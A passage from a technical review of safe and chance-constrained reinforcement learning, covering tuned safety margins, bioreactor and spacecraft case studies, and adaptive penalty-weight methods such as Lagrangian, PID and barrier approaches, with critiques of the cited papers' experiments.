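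They adjust the margins with Broyden's method, which uses earlier trials to estimate how the probability responds to each margin and then steps towards the required value. On the phycocyanin reactor, this reduced the share of batches with a violation from 82% to 1%. The drawback is that the controller has to solve a small optimisation problem at every interval. This took about 0.03 seconds in their second case study, which is negligible for a reactor whose settings change every 20 hours. A large change in the margins could also make the estimated returns less accurate, because the networks were trained on batches run with other margins.

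Steps based on differences between trials are sensitive to noise. Suppose a policy is safe in 95% of batches, and one with a wider margin is safe in 96%. If each is tested on 1,000 independent batches, there is roughly a one in seven chance that the less safe policy looks at least as safe, making it appear that a wider margin reduces safety. Testing both policies on the same starting concentrations and growth parameters makes such mistakes less likely.

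Pan and colleagues write one equation for each limit, so there are as many equations as margins. But if two limits each hold with probability 99%, Boole's inequality guarantees only 98% for both together. Using the joint probability instead gives a single equation for several margins, which has many solutions. A designer can make the solution unique by scaling all the margins by a common factor and finding that factor by bisection, which takes no more computation with ten limits than with one. The resulting policy meets the requirement, but a constrained search over separate multipliers may find a policy that is equally safe and makes more product.

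## What experiments on simulated systems found

In the published bioreactor experiments, policies trained with tuned margins stayed within their limits in 97% to 100% of simulated batches. Their product or reward was 2% to 11% lower than that of controllers that often broke the limits. The experiments are weaker evidence that the method is better than other ways of controlling a reactor, because the controllers used for comparison did not account for uncertainty.

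### Phycocyanin with and without margins

Petsagkourakis and colleagues compared policies trained using the same penalty, with and without tuned margins. In their first experiment, the designer knew the reactor's equations, but three parameters that govern how growth responds to light and nitrate varied with a standard deviation of 10%.

The second experiment replaces the equations with a Gaussian process fitted to eight batches, and the varying parameters with random disturbances and measurement noise. The team ran each final policy through 1,000 simulated batches.

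| Experiment | Required probability | Safe batches, no margins | Safe batches, tuned margins | Final product, no margins | Final product, tuned margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known equations | 99% | 51% | 100% | 0.167 | 0.163 |
| Gaussian process | 95% | 24% | 97% | 0.171 | 0.153 |

The margins reduced the product by 2.4% in the first experiment and 10.5% in the second. The larger loss cannot be attributed to the learned model, because the type of noise, the required probability and the form of the penalty also changed, the last from linear to quadratic.

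The first experiment is hard to reproduce because the paper gives its penalty weight $\kappa$ as 0.1 in one place and 1 in another. With a weight of 1, the linear penalty subtracts about 6% of the final product's value for each interval with nitrate 1% above its ceiling, but with a weight of 0.1 it subtracts only 0.6%. The quadratic penalty in the second experiment, with a weight of 1, subtracts 0.06% for the same violation. Such a small penalty may help explain why only 24% of batches were safe without margins.

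If $\kappa$ is too small, there may be no policy that passes the safety test. Petsagkourakis and colleagues remark that the limits will hold whatever the value of $\kappa$, but their theorem covers only policies that have already passed that test. In the noise-free tank, a weight below 1 lets the target grow without limit regardless of where the penalty starts, so no margin can help.

The paper also does not state whether the second experiment's 1,000 test batches came from the reactor's equations, which generated the eight training batches, or from the Gaussian process. If they came from the Gaussian process, the 97% measures safety only on the model and provides no evidence about the model's errors.

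### Lutein: from the learned model to a simulated plant

Mowbray and colleagues trained a policy on a Gaussian process fitted to 32 batches, then tested it separately on that model and on the differential equations that stood in for the plant. Six parameters in the simulated plant vary with a standard deviation of 2.5%, which they call 5% uncertainty and describe as the low end for such processes.

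The policy can change the light and the nitrate inflow once every 24 hours. The reward is mainly four times the final lutein concentration, with small deductions for leftover nitrate and for changes in the settings. The constraints limit biomass and the ratio of lutein to biomass, and set a minimum nitrate level to protect cell growth. The printed nitrate limit has a sign error. It requires a concentration above −150 milligrams per litre, which is always true, when the intended minimum is presumably 150. If the code contains the same error, the experiment tested only two limits.

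The policy broke no limit in 500 batches on the learned model or in 500 on the simulated plant. Its average reward was 15.29 on the model and 15.23 on the plant. Mowbray and colleagues suggest that this gap could come from the limited number of batches or from a small error in the model. The gap is about nine standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. An error of about 0.4% in predicted lutein would account for it, so the model slightly overestimated the reward but was very accurate where the policy operated.

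The experiments compared the policy with two standard controllers. One was open-loop optimisation, which computes all the settings before the batch starts and never reacts to measurements. The experiments used four such schedules, each computed for a different starting state. The other was nonlinear model predictive control, which measures the state at every interval and re-optimises the remaining settings.

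| Controller on the simulated plant | Batches within every limit | Average reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy with tuned margins | 100% | 15.23 | 0.10 |
| Open-loop optimisation, four schedules | 4.8% to 6.8% | 16.61 to 16.68 | about 0.25 |
| Nonlinear model predictive control | 14.8% | 11.58 | 4.07 |

The policy earned about 8.5% less than the open-loop schedules, which broke a limit in more than 90% of batches. It was safer and more productive than predictive control.

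### Why the rivals did so badly

Both competing methods used the plant's own equations with average parameter values, which is better information than 32 batches can provide. But they treated those averages as certain and left no margin. The most productive schedule runs right up to the limits, so even small variations push many batches over them.

Predictive control had a further problem. Once the plant had crossed a limit, there was often no choice of settings that satisfied all the limits, and the optimiser failed. The controller then solved a substitute problem, which adds a term for each limit to the objective. For the ratio of lutein to biomass, the printed formula subtracts

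$$10\,(c_L-1.67\,c_X)$$

in each remaining interval, where $c_L$ is the lutein concentration and $c_X$ the biomass. A penalty on violations would apply only when this quantity is positive, but the printed term applies all the time. An extra unit of lutein therefore costs 10 in each of those intervals, while the task reward adds only 4 for it at the end of the batch. Mowbray and colleagues found that the substitute problem considerably improved the controller. Even so, if the code resembles the formula, it discouraged the controller from making lutein, which could explain part of the low average of 11.58. The printed problem also keeps the original limits as strict requirements, which would make it as unsolvable as the first, so it probably differs from what they ran.

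Mowbray and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark leaves out stochastic model predictive control, which also optimises the settings during the batch but allows for uncertainty. They expect their method to be competitive with it. *Stochastic data-driven model predictive control using Gaussian processes* (2019) had already described a suitable version. It combines a learned model with safety margins for a bioprocess that also has limits on nitrate and on the ratio of product to biomass, and adjusts the margins over 16 rounds. The phycocyanin study shares three authors with this paper and took its reactor parameters from it. Without a comparison with stochastic model predictive control, the lutein results show that a controller with margins is safer than one without, but not that reinforcement learning is a better way to use the margins.

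### What made the lutein policy safe

Mowbray and colleagues believe their policy did better both because it responds to measurements and because it was trained with a model of the uncertainty. They say they cannot separate the two effects without more experiments.

The paper's plot of the control settings suggests that feedback contributed little. The policy chose nearly the same settings in every batch, and the band of one standard deviation around the average is almost invisible. The paper takes this consistency as a sign of robustness, but it also means that the controller is close to a fixed schedule. Open-loop optimisation with suitable margins might therefore be almost as safe and productive, which would be easy to test.

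The study also reports no results for policies trained without the variance penalty or without margins. It aimed to test whether the variance penalty keeps the policy in regions where the model is accurate. The close match between model and plant is consistent with that, but it might have been just as close without the penalty, since the model was accurate to within a few per cent across the training batches. Results for a policy trained with the penalty weight of 34 and no margins would be equally informative, because the score used to search for multipliers did little to discourage unsafe policies.

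As the section on margins showed, 500 clean batches are too few to establish the required 99.9% safety. The test also covers only errors from fitting a model to limited data, because the same equations generated the training data and the test batches, and the controller received exact state measurements. It does not cover anything the equations leave out, such as an unexpected change in the cells' metabolism.

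### Penalising a quantile

A study of spacecraft trajectories takes a different approach to the penalty and has a stronger benchmark. Chaudhary, Armellin and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Agnostic Robust Trajectory Optimization via Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, simulate 512 trajectories together in each training episode. Let $z$ be the amount by which a trajectory exceeds a limit, with negative values for trajectories that respect it. For a permitted risk of 5%, they sort the 512 values and penalise the 487th smallest if it is positive:

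$$\kappa\,\big[\hat q_{0.95}(z)\big]_+^{\,p}.$$

Here $\hat q_{0.95}$ is the estimated 95% quantile, $\kappa$ is the penalty weight and the exponent $p$ is at least 1. The penalty is zero when at most 25 of the 512 trajectories break the limit. The penalty therefore includes the required probability and needs no separate margin.

In the noisy tank, the 95% quantile of the level is $u+0.82$, so with $p=1$ and an exact quantile the controller maximises $u-\kappa\max(0,u+0.82-10)$. Any weight $\kappa$ above 1 gives the correct target of 9.18. With 512 fills per estimate, the estimated quantile varies, and a large weight makes the controller slightly too cautious. At a weight of 20, about 3.6% of fills overflow. If the reward triples, this rises to about 4.1%, compared with 15% under a linear penalty on each fill with the same weight. Changing the amount of noise does not affect the overflow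 rate.

Because the reward depends on a group of trajectories, each training episode takes many more simulations. Chaudhary and colleagues reduce what the policy has to learn by first computing a trajectory that ignores uncertainty. The policy then adjusts the planned controls and sets how strongly the spacecraft corrects each deviation from the plan.

The main test is a 349-day flight from Earth to Mars with 21 opportunities to fire the engine. The spacecraft's initial position and velocity are uncertain. Each engine firing must stay below a maximum size with probability 95%, and the spacecraft must arrive within Mars's sphere of influence, a radius of 577,000 kilometres, with the same probability. Another constraint limits the spread of the arrival states. Training took about ten hours, and the final test used 100,000 new trajectories.

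The benchmark is a robust optimisation method by Marmo, Zavoli and Ozaki that accounts for uncertainty. Fuel use, measured as total change in velocity, was at most 12.66 kilometres per second in 95% of the learned policy's flights, 5.5% less than the benchmark's 13.40. All 100,000 flights arrived within the required radius. A second policy, trained for uniformly rather than normally distributed starting errors, needed 13.08 kilometres per second and also arrived every time.

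The saving may partly reflect a less accurate aim. The learned policy's arrival points were less spread out than the benchmark's, but their average was about 108,000 kilometres off target in one direction, compared with about 400 kilometres for the benchmark. The reward penalises distance only beyond the required radius, so it does not discourage off-centre arrivals within it. The 95% requirement applies to each engine firing separately, so the probability that all 21 stay below the maximum could be lower than 95%.

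Chaudhary and colleagues then added random disturbances that were absent from training. The policy met every requirement until the disturbances reached about 30 times their nominal size, when the spread at arrival became too wide. At 60 times, only 61% of flights arrived within the radius. Disturbances of nominal size had almost no effect on fuel use or accuracy, so the factor of 30 is less impressive than it sounds.

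They also trained a policy to land a rocket from an altitude of 3,000 metres in 20 seconds. On average, it used 28 kilograms (0.6%) more propellant than the plan that ignored uncertainty. With disturbances, the horizontal touchdown position had a standard deviation of 0.97 metres, just inside the limit of 1 metre. The rocket also had to stay inside a cone during its descent, but this limit applied only to the average trajectory, so an individual rocket could leave the cone without penalty. This is the weakest of the three meanings of "safe" in the background section. They did not compare the policy with a robust method in this test.

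Using the quantile removes the need to search for margins, but Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that the designer still has to choose the weights, the quantities to penalise and their scaling. For the Mars flight, they set the weights by hand to 40 for fuel, 400 for oversized firings, 100 for missing the target region and 50 million for excessive spread at arrival. For the landing, the weight on excessive spread was 100. They also acknowledge that the resulting guarantees are only as good as the simulator.

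### The step to physical equipment

*A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes both bioreactor methods and mentions no trial of either on a physical plant. Mowbray and del Rio Chanona, who worked on the original studies, also co-wrote the survey. The walking robot experiment described earlier did use real hardware, but it penalized the model's uncertainty, not violations of a limit.

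A physical trial could quickly reveal errors in the model, but it could not realistically confirm the required probability. A lutein batch lasts six days, so the 59 violation-free batches needed to support even a 95% probability would occupy one reactor for almost a year. The 2,995 needed for 99.9% would take about 49 years.

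## Adjusting the penalty weight while the policy trains

The Bayesian outer search trains a new policy for every setting it tries. The main alternative is to train one policy and adjust the penalty weight during training, usually by raising the weight while the policy violates a limit and lowering it otherwise. This needs one training run instead of up to 19, but the weight and the policy respond to each other and can oscillate. In addition, most of these methods control an average cost, whereas a chance constraint limits a probability.

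### A rising schedule

The simplest schedule raises the weight as training proceeds, regardless of violations. *A Dynamic Penalty Function Approach for Constraint-Handling in Reinforcement Learning* (Yoo, Zavala and Lee, 2020) uses one because the value network fits poorly where a large penalty makes the value drop suddenly. The weight starts small and doubles, up to a cap, each time the network's training error falls below 30% of its maximum.

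They tested the schedule on a simulated vehicle that had to reach a target position with little acceleration while keeping its position and speed within bounds. For each type of penalty they trained 100 agents with different random seeds.

| Penalty | Agents within all limits | Within all limits at low cost | Average violation of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed charge of 20 | 82 | 42 | 0.95 |
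| Linear, weight 20 | 62 | 48 | 2.05 |
| Linear, weight rising from 0.05 to 20 | 93 | 83 | 0.14 |

The two linear penalties end up identical, so the improvement from 48 agents to 83 comes entirely from the easier start. But the designer still has to choose the final weight. A schedule that ends at 20 has the same optimum as a constant weight of 20, so the resulting risk still depends on the size of the reward.

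### A multiplier that follows the violation

A Lagrange multiplier update sets the weight from the violation itself. After each policy update, the algorithm estimates the average cost $J_c$, compares it with the limit $d$, and changes the multiplier with a step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_c-d)\big).$$

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes $\lambda$ as a learned penalty weight for violating the constraint. If $\lambda$ settles at a positive value, the average cost must equal the limit, so the designer does not need to know the right weight in advance.

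The multiplier may not settle, however. In the noise-free tank, the correct target is 10 and the correct multiplier is 1. Lagrangian methods subtract $\lambda(u-10)$ from the reward both above and below the limit. With a policy step size of 1, the target therefore changes by $1-\lambda$ at each step. The table starts from a target of 9 and a multiplier of 0, with $\eta=0.5$. Its last two columns add a proportional term, explained below.

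| Step | Multiplier | Target | Multiplier with proportional term | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.00 | 0 | 10.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 11.00 | 0 | 11.00 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 11.50 | 1.00 | 11.00 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 11.25 | 1.50 | 10.50 |
| 5 | 1.88 | 10.38 | 1.50 | 10.00 |
| 6 | 2.06 | 9.31 | 1.25 | 9.75 |
| 7 | 1.72 | 8.59 | 1.00 | 9.75 |
| 8 | 1.02 | 8.58 | 0.88 | 9.88 |
| 9 | 0.30 | 9.27 | 0.88 | 10.00 |
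| 10 | 0 | 10.27 | 0.94 | 10.06 |

With the plain multiplier, the target passes the limit at step 2, but the multiplier does not exceed 1 until step 4 because it has to accumulate violations first. By the time the target is back below 10, the multiplier is twice its correct value and pushes the target down to 8.58, and then the cycle repeats. The target averages about 10 over a cycle, but a policy taken from a single step could have a target 1.5 too high or 1.4 too low.

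A smaller step size makes this worse. With $\eta=0.05$, the multiplier adjusts more slowly, and the target climbs to 14.5. The tank is an extreme case because its reward is linear, and a reward that levels off would damp the swings.

### Proportional and integral control

*Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (Peng, Duan and colleagues, 2021) treats weight adjustment as a feedback control problem, in which the policy is the system to be controlled, the weight is the control signal and the violation is the error. A Lagrange multiplier is then an integral controller, whose output depends on the sum of past errors. A quadratic penalty is a proportional controller, because its slope, $2\kappa$ times the violation, depends only on the current error.

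A proportional controller responds at once but leaves a steady error. In the tank, this error is the violation of $1/(2\kappa)$ that remains under the quadratic penalty. A larger weight shrinks this error but eventually makes the updates oscillate. An integral controller leaves no steady error but responds more slowly.

Peng and colleagues therefore add the two. In the right-hand columns of the table, the multiplier is the accumulated sum plus 0.5 times the current violation. It peaks at 1.5 instead of 2.06, and the target's swings die away.

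Their method controls the probability of staying within the limit at every step, measured as the share $p$ of simulated rollouts that do so. The error is the shortfall $(1-\alpha)-p$, so the method targets the joint chance constraint directly. Counting safe rollouts gives no usable gradient, because a small change in the policy usually leaves the count unchanged. Peng and colleagues therefore replace the count with a smooth approximation and differentiate it through the dynamics model. Their method reached the required safety at least five times faster than a version that estimated the gradient with PPO.

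When the requirement is strict, the shortfall can be much further above zero than below it. With a requirement of 99.9%, a policy that is safe in half of its rollouts adds 0.499 to the accumulated sum in one update. A policy that is safe in all of them subtracts only 0.001, so it takes 499 updates to cancel that one, and the policy is far too cautious in the meantime. Peng and colleagues avoid this by leaving the sum unchanged when the shortfall is above 0.2 and adding only 30% of the shortfall when it is between 0.05 and 0.2.

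They tested the method on a simulated car that earns reward for driving fast and close behind another car, but must stay more than 2 metres away for 40 steps. The method met the requirement when the probability of keeping that distance had to be 90% and when it had to be 99.9%. Quadratic penalties with weights of 12 and 80 met neither requirement, and the larger weight also made training oscillate. A plain multiplier roughly met both, but it oscillated at 90% and earned less reward.

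With the 90% requirement, the average probability of safety ranged from 88.2% to 91.6% across 13 combinations of controller settings, and it was below 90% in six of them. One would expect this from a controller that steers towards the requirement instead of staying above it.

Peng and colleagues also ran a trained policy on a real wheeled robot, which had to avoid a second robot with a required probability of 99%. It got past the second robot in all five scenarios, including two in which the experimenters drove the second robot at it or blocked its way. Five runs cannot confirm a probability of 99%, but they show that a policy trained this way can work outside the simulator. The dynamics model was crude, and the team chose the model's noise levels from experience.

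### Adjusting for model error with plant data

A controller that measures violations only on the learned model cannot correct the model's errors. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, take their feedback from the real environment instead. Their method, CAP, adds a multiple of the model's uncertainty $e(x,u)$ to the predicted cost and requires

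$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(c(x_t,u_t)+\nu\,e(x_t,u_t)\big)\Big]\le d.$$

After each real episode, CAP compares the observed cost with the limit and updates the uncertainty weight:

$$\nu\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \nu+\eta\,(J_c^{\text{plant}}-d)\big).$$

Ma and colleagues call this a proportional-integral controller, but the printed rule contains only the integral part. If the plant violates the limit more than permitted, the weight grows and the next plan avoids uncertain regions more strongly. In the lutein study, the weights on predicted variance stay fixed regardless of violations.

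For finite sets of states and actions, CAP guarantees that if $e$ is a certain bound on the model's error, any policy that satisfies the inflated limit on the model also satisfies the true limit on the plant with high probability. But the bound is very loose. For a grid of 64 squares with four actions and 95% confidence, it falls below 0.1 only after about 7,900 visits to each square-action pair. Ma and colleagues therefore use a smaller estimate and adjust its scale using feedback. On 100 random grids, this version never broke the limit during training, while versions with a fixed weight either broke it or earned less reward.

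Another test of CAP used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with a speed limit that allowed a cost of 152 per episode. After 100 episodes, CAP had a return of 1,456 and a cost of 144, and had broken the limit in an average of 1.7 episodes. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier needed 1,000 episodes to reach a return of 1,437, and broke the limit in 108 of them. A racing game with camera images was harder. The car was never supposed to skid, but under CAP it skidded in 93 of 200 episodes.

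For the lutein reactor, 100 episodes would take 600 days. A few supervised batches could still show whether the variance weights are much too low. But raising the weights would do little about errors where the model's predicted variance is low, such as those from a faulty sensor.

### Changing the penalty's shape

The shape of the penalty can also change during training. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints*, argue that a linear penalty such as P3O's is too weak to correct large violations quickly. Their method, EPO, mixes linear and quadratic penalties. For a rescaled violation $v$ and a mixing weight $a$, the penalty is

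$$\frac{1}{\mu}\big(a\,v+(1-a)\,v^2\big),$$

where $\mu$ shrinks during training, so the penalty as a whole grows. The slope of $v^2$ is steeper than that of $v$ when $v$ is above 1/2, and $v^2$ is larger than $v$ when $v$ is above 1. EPO therefore uses the linear penalty up to 1/2, an equal mixture from there to 1, and the quadratic penalty beyond 1. Two networks learn to predict the linear and the squared violation, but the mixing weight follows this fixed rule and is not learned.

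A finite weight is enough in theory because the penalty is linear near the limit. But the practical version replaces $\max(0,v)$ with the smooth function $\ln(1+e^v)$, which still slopes upwards inside the limit. A policy can therefore reduce its penalty by moving further inside, and a large weight makes the policy too cautious.

Later results fit this explanation. In tests by Belouadah and colleagues on Ant, a four-legged running task with a cost limit of 25, EPO had an average cost of 13.9 and a return of 2,755. Their own method had a cost of 24.5 and a return of 3,232. Gao and colleagues found that EPO satisfied the limits faster than the other methods on navigation tasks, but that PPO with a multiplier had higher returns on two of four running tasks, though its cost fluctuated widely.

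### Recent methods that steady the multiplier

Research in 2026 has concentrated on the multiplier's lag. CSPO, the method of Belouadah and colleagues, combines an ordinary multiplier with the rescaled squared penalty described earlier. The effective weight is

$$\lambda+\frac{a\,[g]_+}{\|\nabla g\|^2},$$

which makes it a proportional-integral controller. With $a=0.5$ and a violation of 1, the added weight is 0.125 if the gradient has length 2, but 2 if it has length 0.5. A steep constraint needs only a small push, and a stronger one would overshoot.

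Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with 11 other methods on nine simulated robot tasks, all with an average cost limit of 25. The table lists return and cost for some of the results. PID control adds proportional and derivative terms to the multiplier, and the derivative term responds to how fast the cost is changing.

| Task | CSPO | Plain multiplier | PID-controlled multiplier | EPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
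| Ant (running) | 3,232 at 24.5 | 3,134 at 24.3 | 3,190 at 25.3 | 2,755 at 13.9 |
| HalfCheetah (running) | 2,008 at 15.5 | 1,841 at 24.6 | 2,798 at 24.2 | 2,102 at 10.9 |
| PointGoal (navigation) | 23.8 at 23.7 | 21.8 at 22.0 | 6.4 at 25.1 | 20.2 at 24.6 |
| PointButton (navigation) | 10.2 at 24.4 | 9.1 at 24.1 | 1.4 at 24.0 | 6.4 at 24.3 |

CSPO did best on the navigation tasks but was clearly not the best on HalfCheetah. The PID-controlled multiplier did well on the running tasks but did much worse than a plain multiplier on navigation, perhaps because its settings suited only the running tasks. CSPO also needs some tuning. Belouadah and colleagues used $a=0.85$ for running and $a=0.3$ for navigation, although they also propose a rule that sets $a$ from the size of the violation.

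Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, start with a loose cost limit and tighten it smoothly, so the multiplier never has to correct a large violation all at once. If the initial cost is 100 and steady and the final limit is 25, the temporary limit falls to 80, 40 and 28 after one, three and five units of a time scale that the designer chooses. The method also estimates unexplained changes in the cost and compensates for them. Its full update is equivalent to a PID controller that follows the moving limit, plus a correction for the limit's curvature, so the moving limit is the main difference from earlier PID methods. The method cut the rate of violations by up to 74% and their size by up to 89%. Zhang and colleagues derive a minimum value for one of the controller's settings, but it depends on how strongly the unknown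 dynamics can change, which the designer can only guess.

The newest method removes the multiplier's memory altogether. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that for a fixed policy the exact multiplier is zero if the cost is below the limit and as large as allowed if it is above. Ordinary updates avoid this jump by taking small steps, which causes the lag. Yu and colleagues instead compute a multiplier from each batch of trajectories by minimising a smooth function. When the result is between zero and its maximum, it satisfies

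$$\lambda=\beta\,(c+m-d),$$

where $c$ is the average cost and $m$ is a second average that gives more weight to trajectories with a high penalised return. The designer chooses $\beta$.

The multiplier can start to rise while the policy is still within the limit, but the final cost then depends on $\beta$. Suppose that every trajectory has the same cost, so that $m=c$, that the limit is 25, and that the correct multiplier is 1. The cost settles at 25 with $\beta=0.04$, at 18.75 with $\beta=0.08$, and at 37.5 with $\beta=0.02$. A corollary in the paper gives the value of $\beta$ that makes the result optimal, but the formula contains the unknown correct multiplier, so the designer has again replaced one parameter to tune with another, as with a proportional controller.

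On HASARD, a set of first-person games with safety limits, the method earned a higher average reward than the human baseline in 6 of 18 settings while staying within the cost limit. In four of those six, its cost was also lower than the human baseline's.

All these methods use one multiplier per limit for the whole task. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a network that gives each state its own multiplier, so a limit can apply in each state instead of on average. The network makes the multipliers oscillate more, so the method adds a quadratic penalty to steady them.

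### Penalties that start inside the limit

Two other recent methods start the penalty before the policy reaches the limit. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a barrier, a penalty that becomes steeper as the policy approaches the limit. At a distance $s$ inside the limit, its slope is $1/(\tau s)$. Close to the limit, the slope stops rising once it reaches $\tau$, so the penalty stays finite even if the policy crosses the limit.

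In the noise-free tank with $\tau=10$, the best target is 9.9, where the barrier's slope equals 1. The barrier thus creates a safety margin whose width depends on the reward and not on the noise. If the reward triples, the margin shrinks from 0.1 to 0.033. A chance constraint would require the same margin in both cases.

Yang and colleagues tested four running robots, each limited to half the cost of an unconstrained agent. On every robot, their method had the highest return of the methods whose average cost was within the limit. On the Walker robot, it had a return of 3,572 at a cost of 313, under a limit of 333, while the next best method within the limit had a return of 2,785. An older barrier method had higher returns on Ant and HalfCheetah but exceeded the cost limit on both. Yang and colleagues also overstate one proposition, that their method has strictly fewer total violations than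 Lagrangian methods from any starting policy. This is impossible if neither method ever breaks the limit.

*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) extends a linear penalty with a small bonus for staying inside the limit. The bonus levels off, so a policy gains little by moving far inside the limit. For a violation $v$ below zero, the penalty is $\kappa w(e^{v/w}-1)$, where $w$ sets the width of the region in which the bonus changes. The weight $\kappa$ stays fixed during training.

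Their theorem states that the solution matches that of the constrained problem whenever $\kappa$ is at least the largest multiplier, but the tank is a counterexample. With $\kappa=20$ and $w=0.5$, the best target is 8.5 instead of 10, because just below the limit the bonus is still worth more than the lost reward. In experiments, a width of 0.1 gave higher rewards but frequent violations, while 0.5 worked better on the running tasks. The width is therefore another margin the designer has to tune.

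### Comparison with an outer search

An adaptive weight saves the most computation when a single run requires a lot of it. It saves less if the designer has to repeat the run to tune the controller, which the different settings for running and navigation suggest may be necessary.

Training is more stable in an outer search because the reward stays fixed while each policy trains. With an adaptive weight, the reward changes after every update, and the final policy depends partly on where in a cycle training stops. Saving several late policies and testing each reduces this risk but brings back the selection effect described in the section on margins.

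Adaptive weights handle many limits more easily than Bayesian optimisation, which needs more trials as the number of multipliers grows. Each limit has its own multiplier, and all of them update in the same run, so ten limits add little computation. But a joint requirement on all the limits gives only one measured probability, and so only one error signal. To give each limit its own signal, the designer has to divide the permitted risk among the limits, which makes the policy more cautious than necessary.

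The methods differ most in what they control. The 2026 benchmarks score methods by average cost, which does not show how often individual episodes exceed the limit, while the process-control searches measure the probability that a whole batch is safe.

A designer can make an average-cost method control that probability by setting the cost to 1 for the first violation in each batch and 0 for later ones. Without discounting, the average cost then equals the probability of failure. The state must record whether a violation has already happened. The multiplier becomes a fixed penalty per failed batch, and sometimes no fixed penalty gives the required risk, as in the noisy tank with targets up to 20. In that case, the multiplier would oscillate around 11.25 and the policy would alternate between overflow probabilities of 100% and 1.8%. The average would be 5%, but no single policy would have that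 risk.

Strict requirements also make the feedback noisy. The lutein study simulates 200 batches per update. If a policy is safe in exactly 99.9% of batches, 82% of updates contain no failure and lower the multiplier slightly. The rest raise it by at least four times as much. An outer search can train on small samples and use large ones only to test finished policies.

The final policy needs a test on fresh batches, whichever method sets the weight. A multiplier that works perfectly brings the policy exactly to the requirement, and a policy at that level has at most a 5% chance of passing a test at 95% confidence. The designer should therefore train towards a stricter target, such as 97% for a requirement of 95%.
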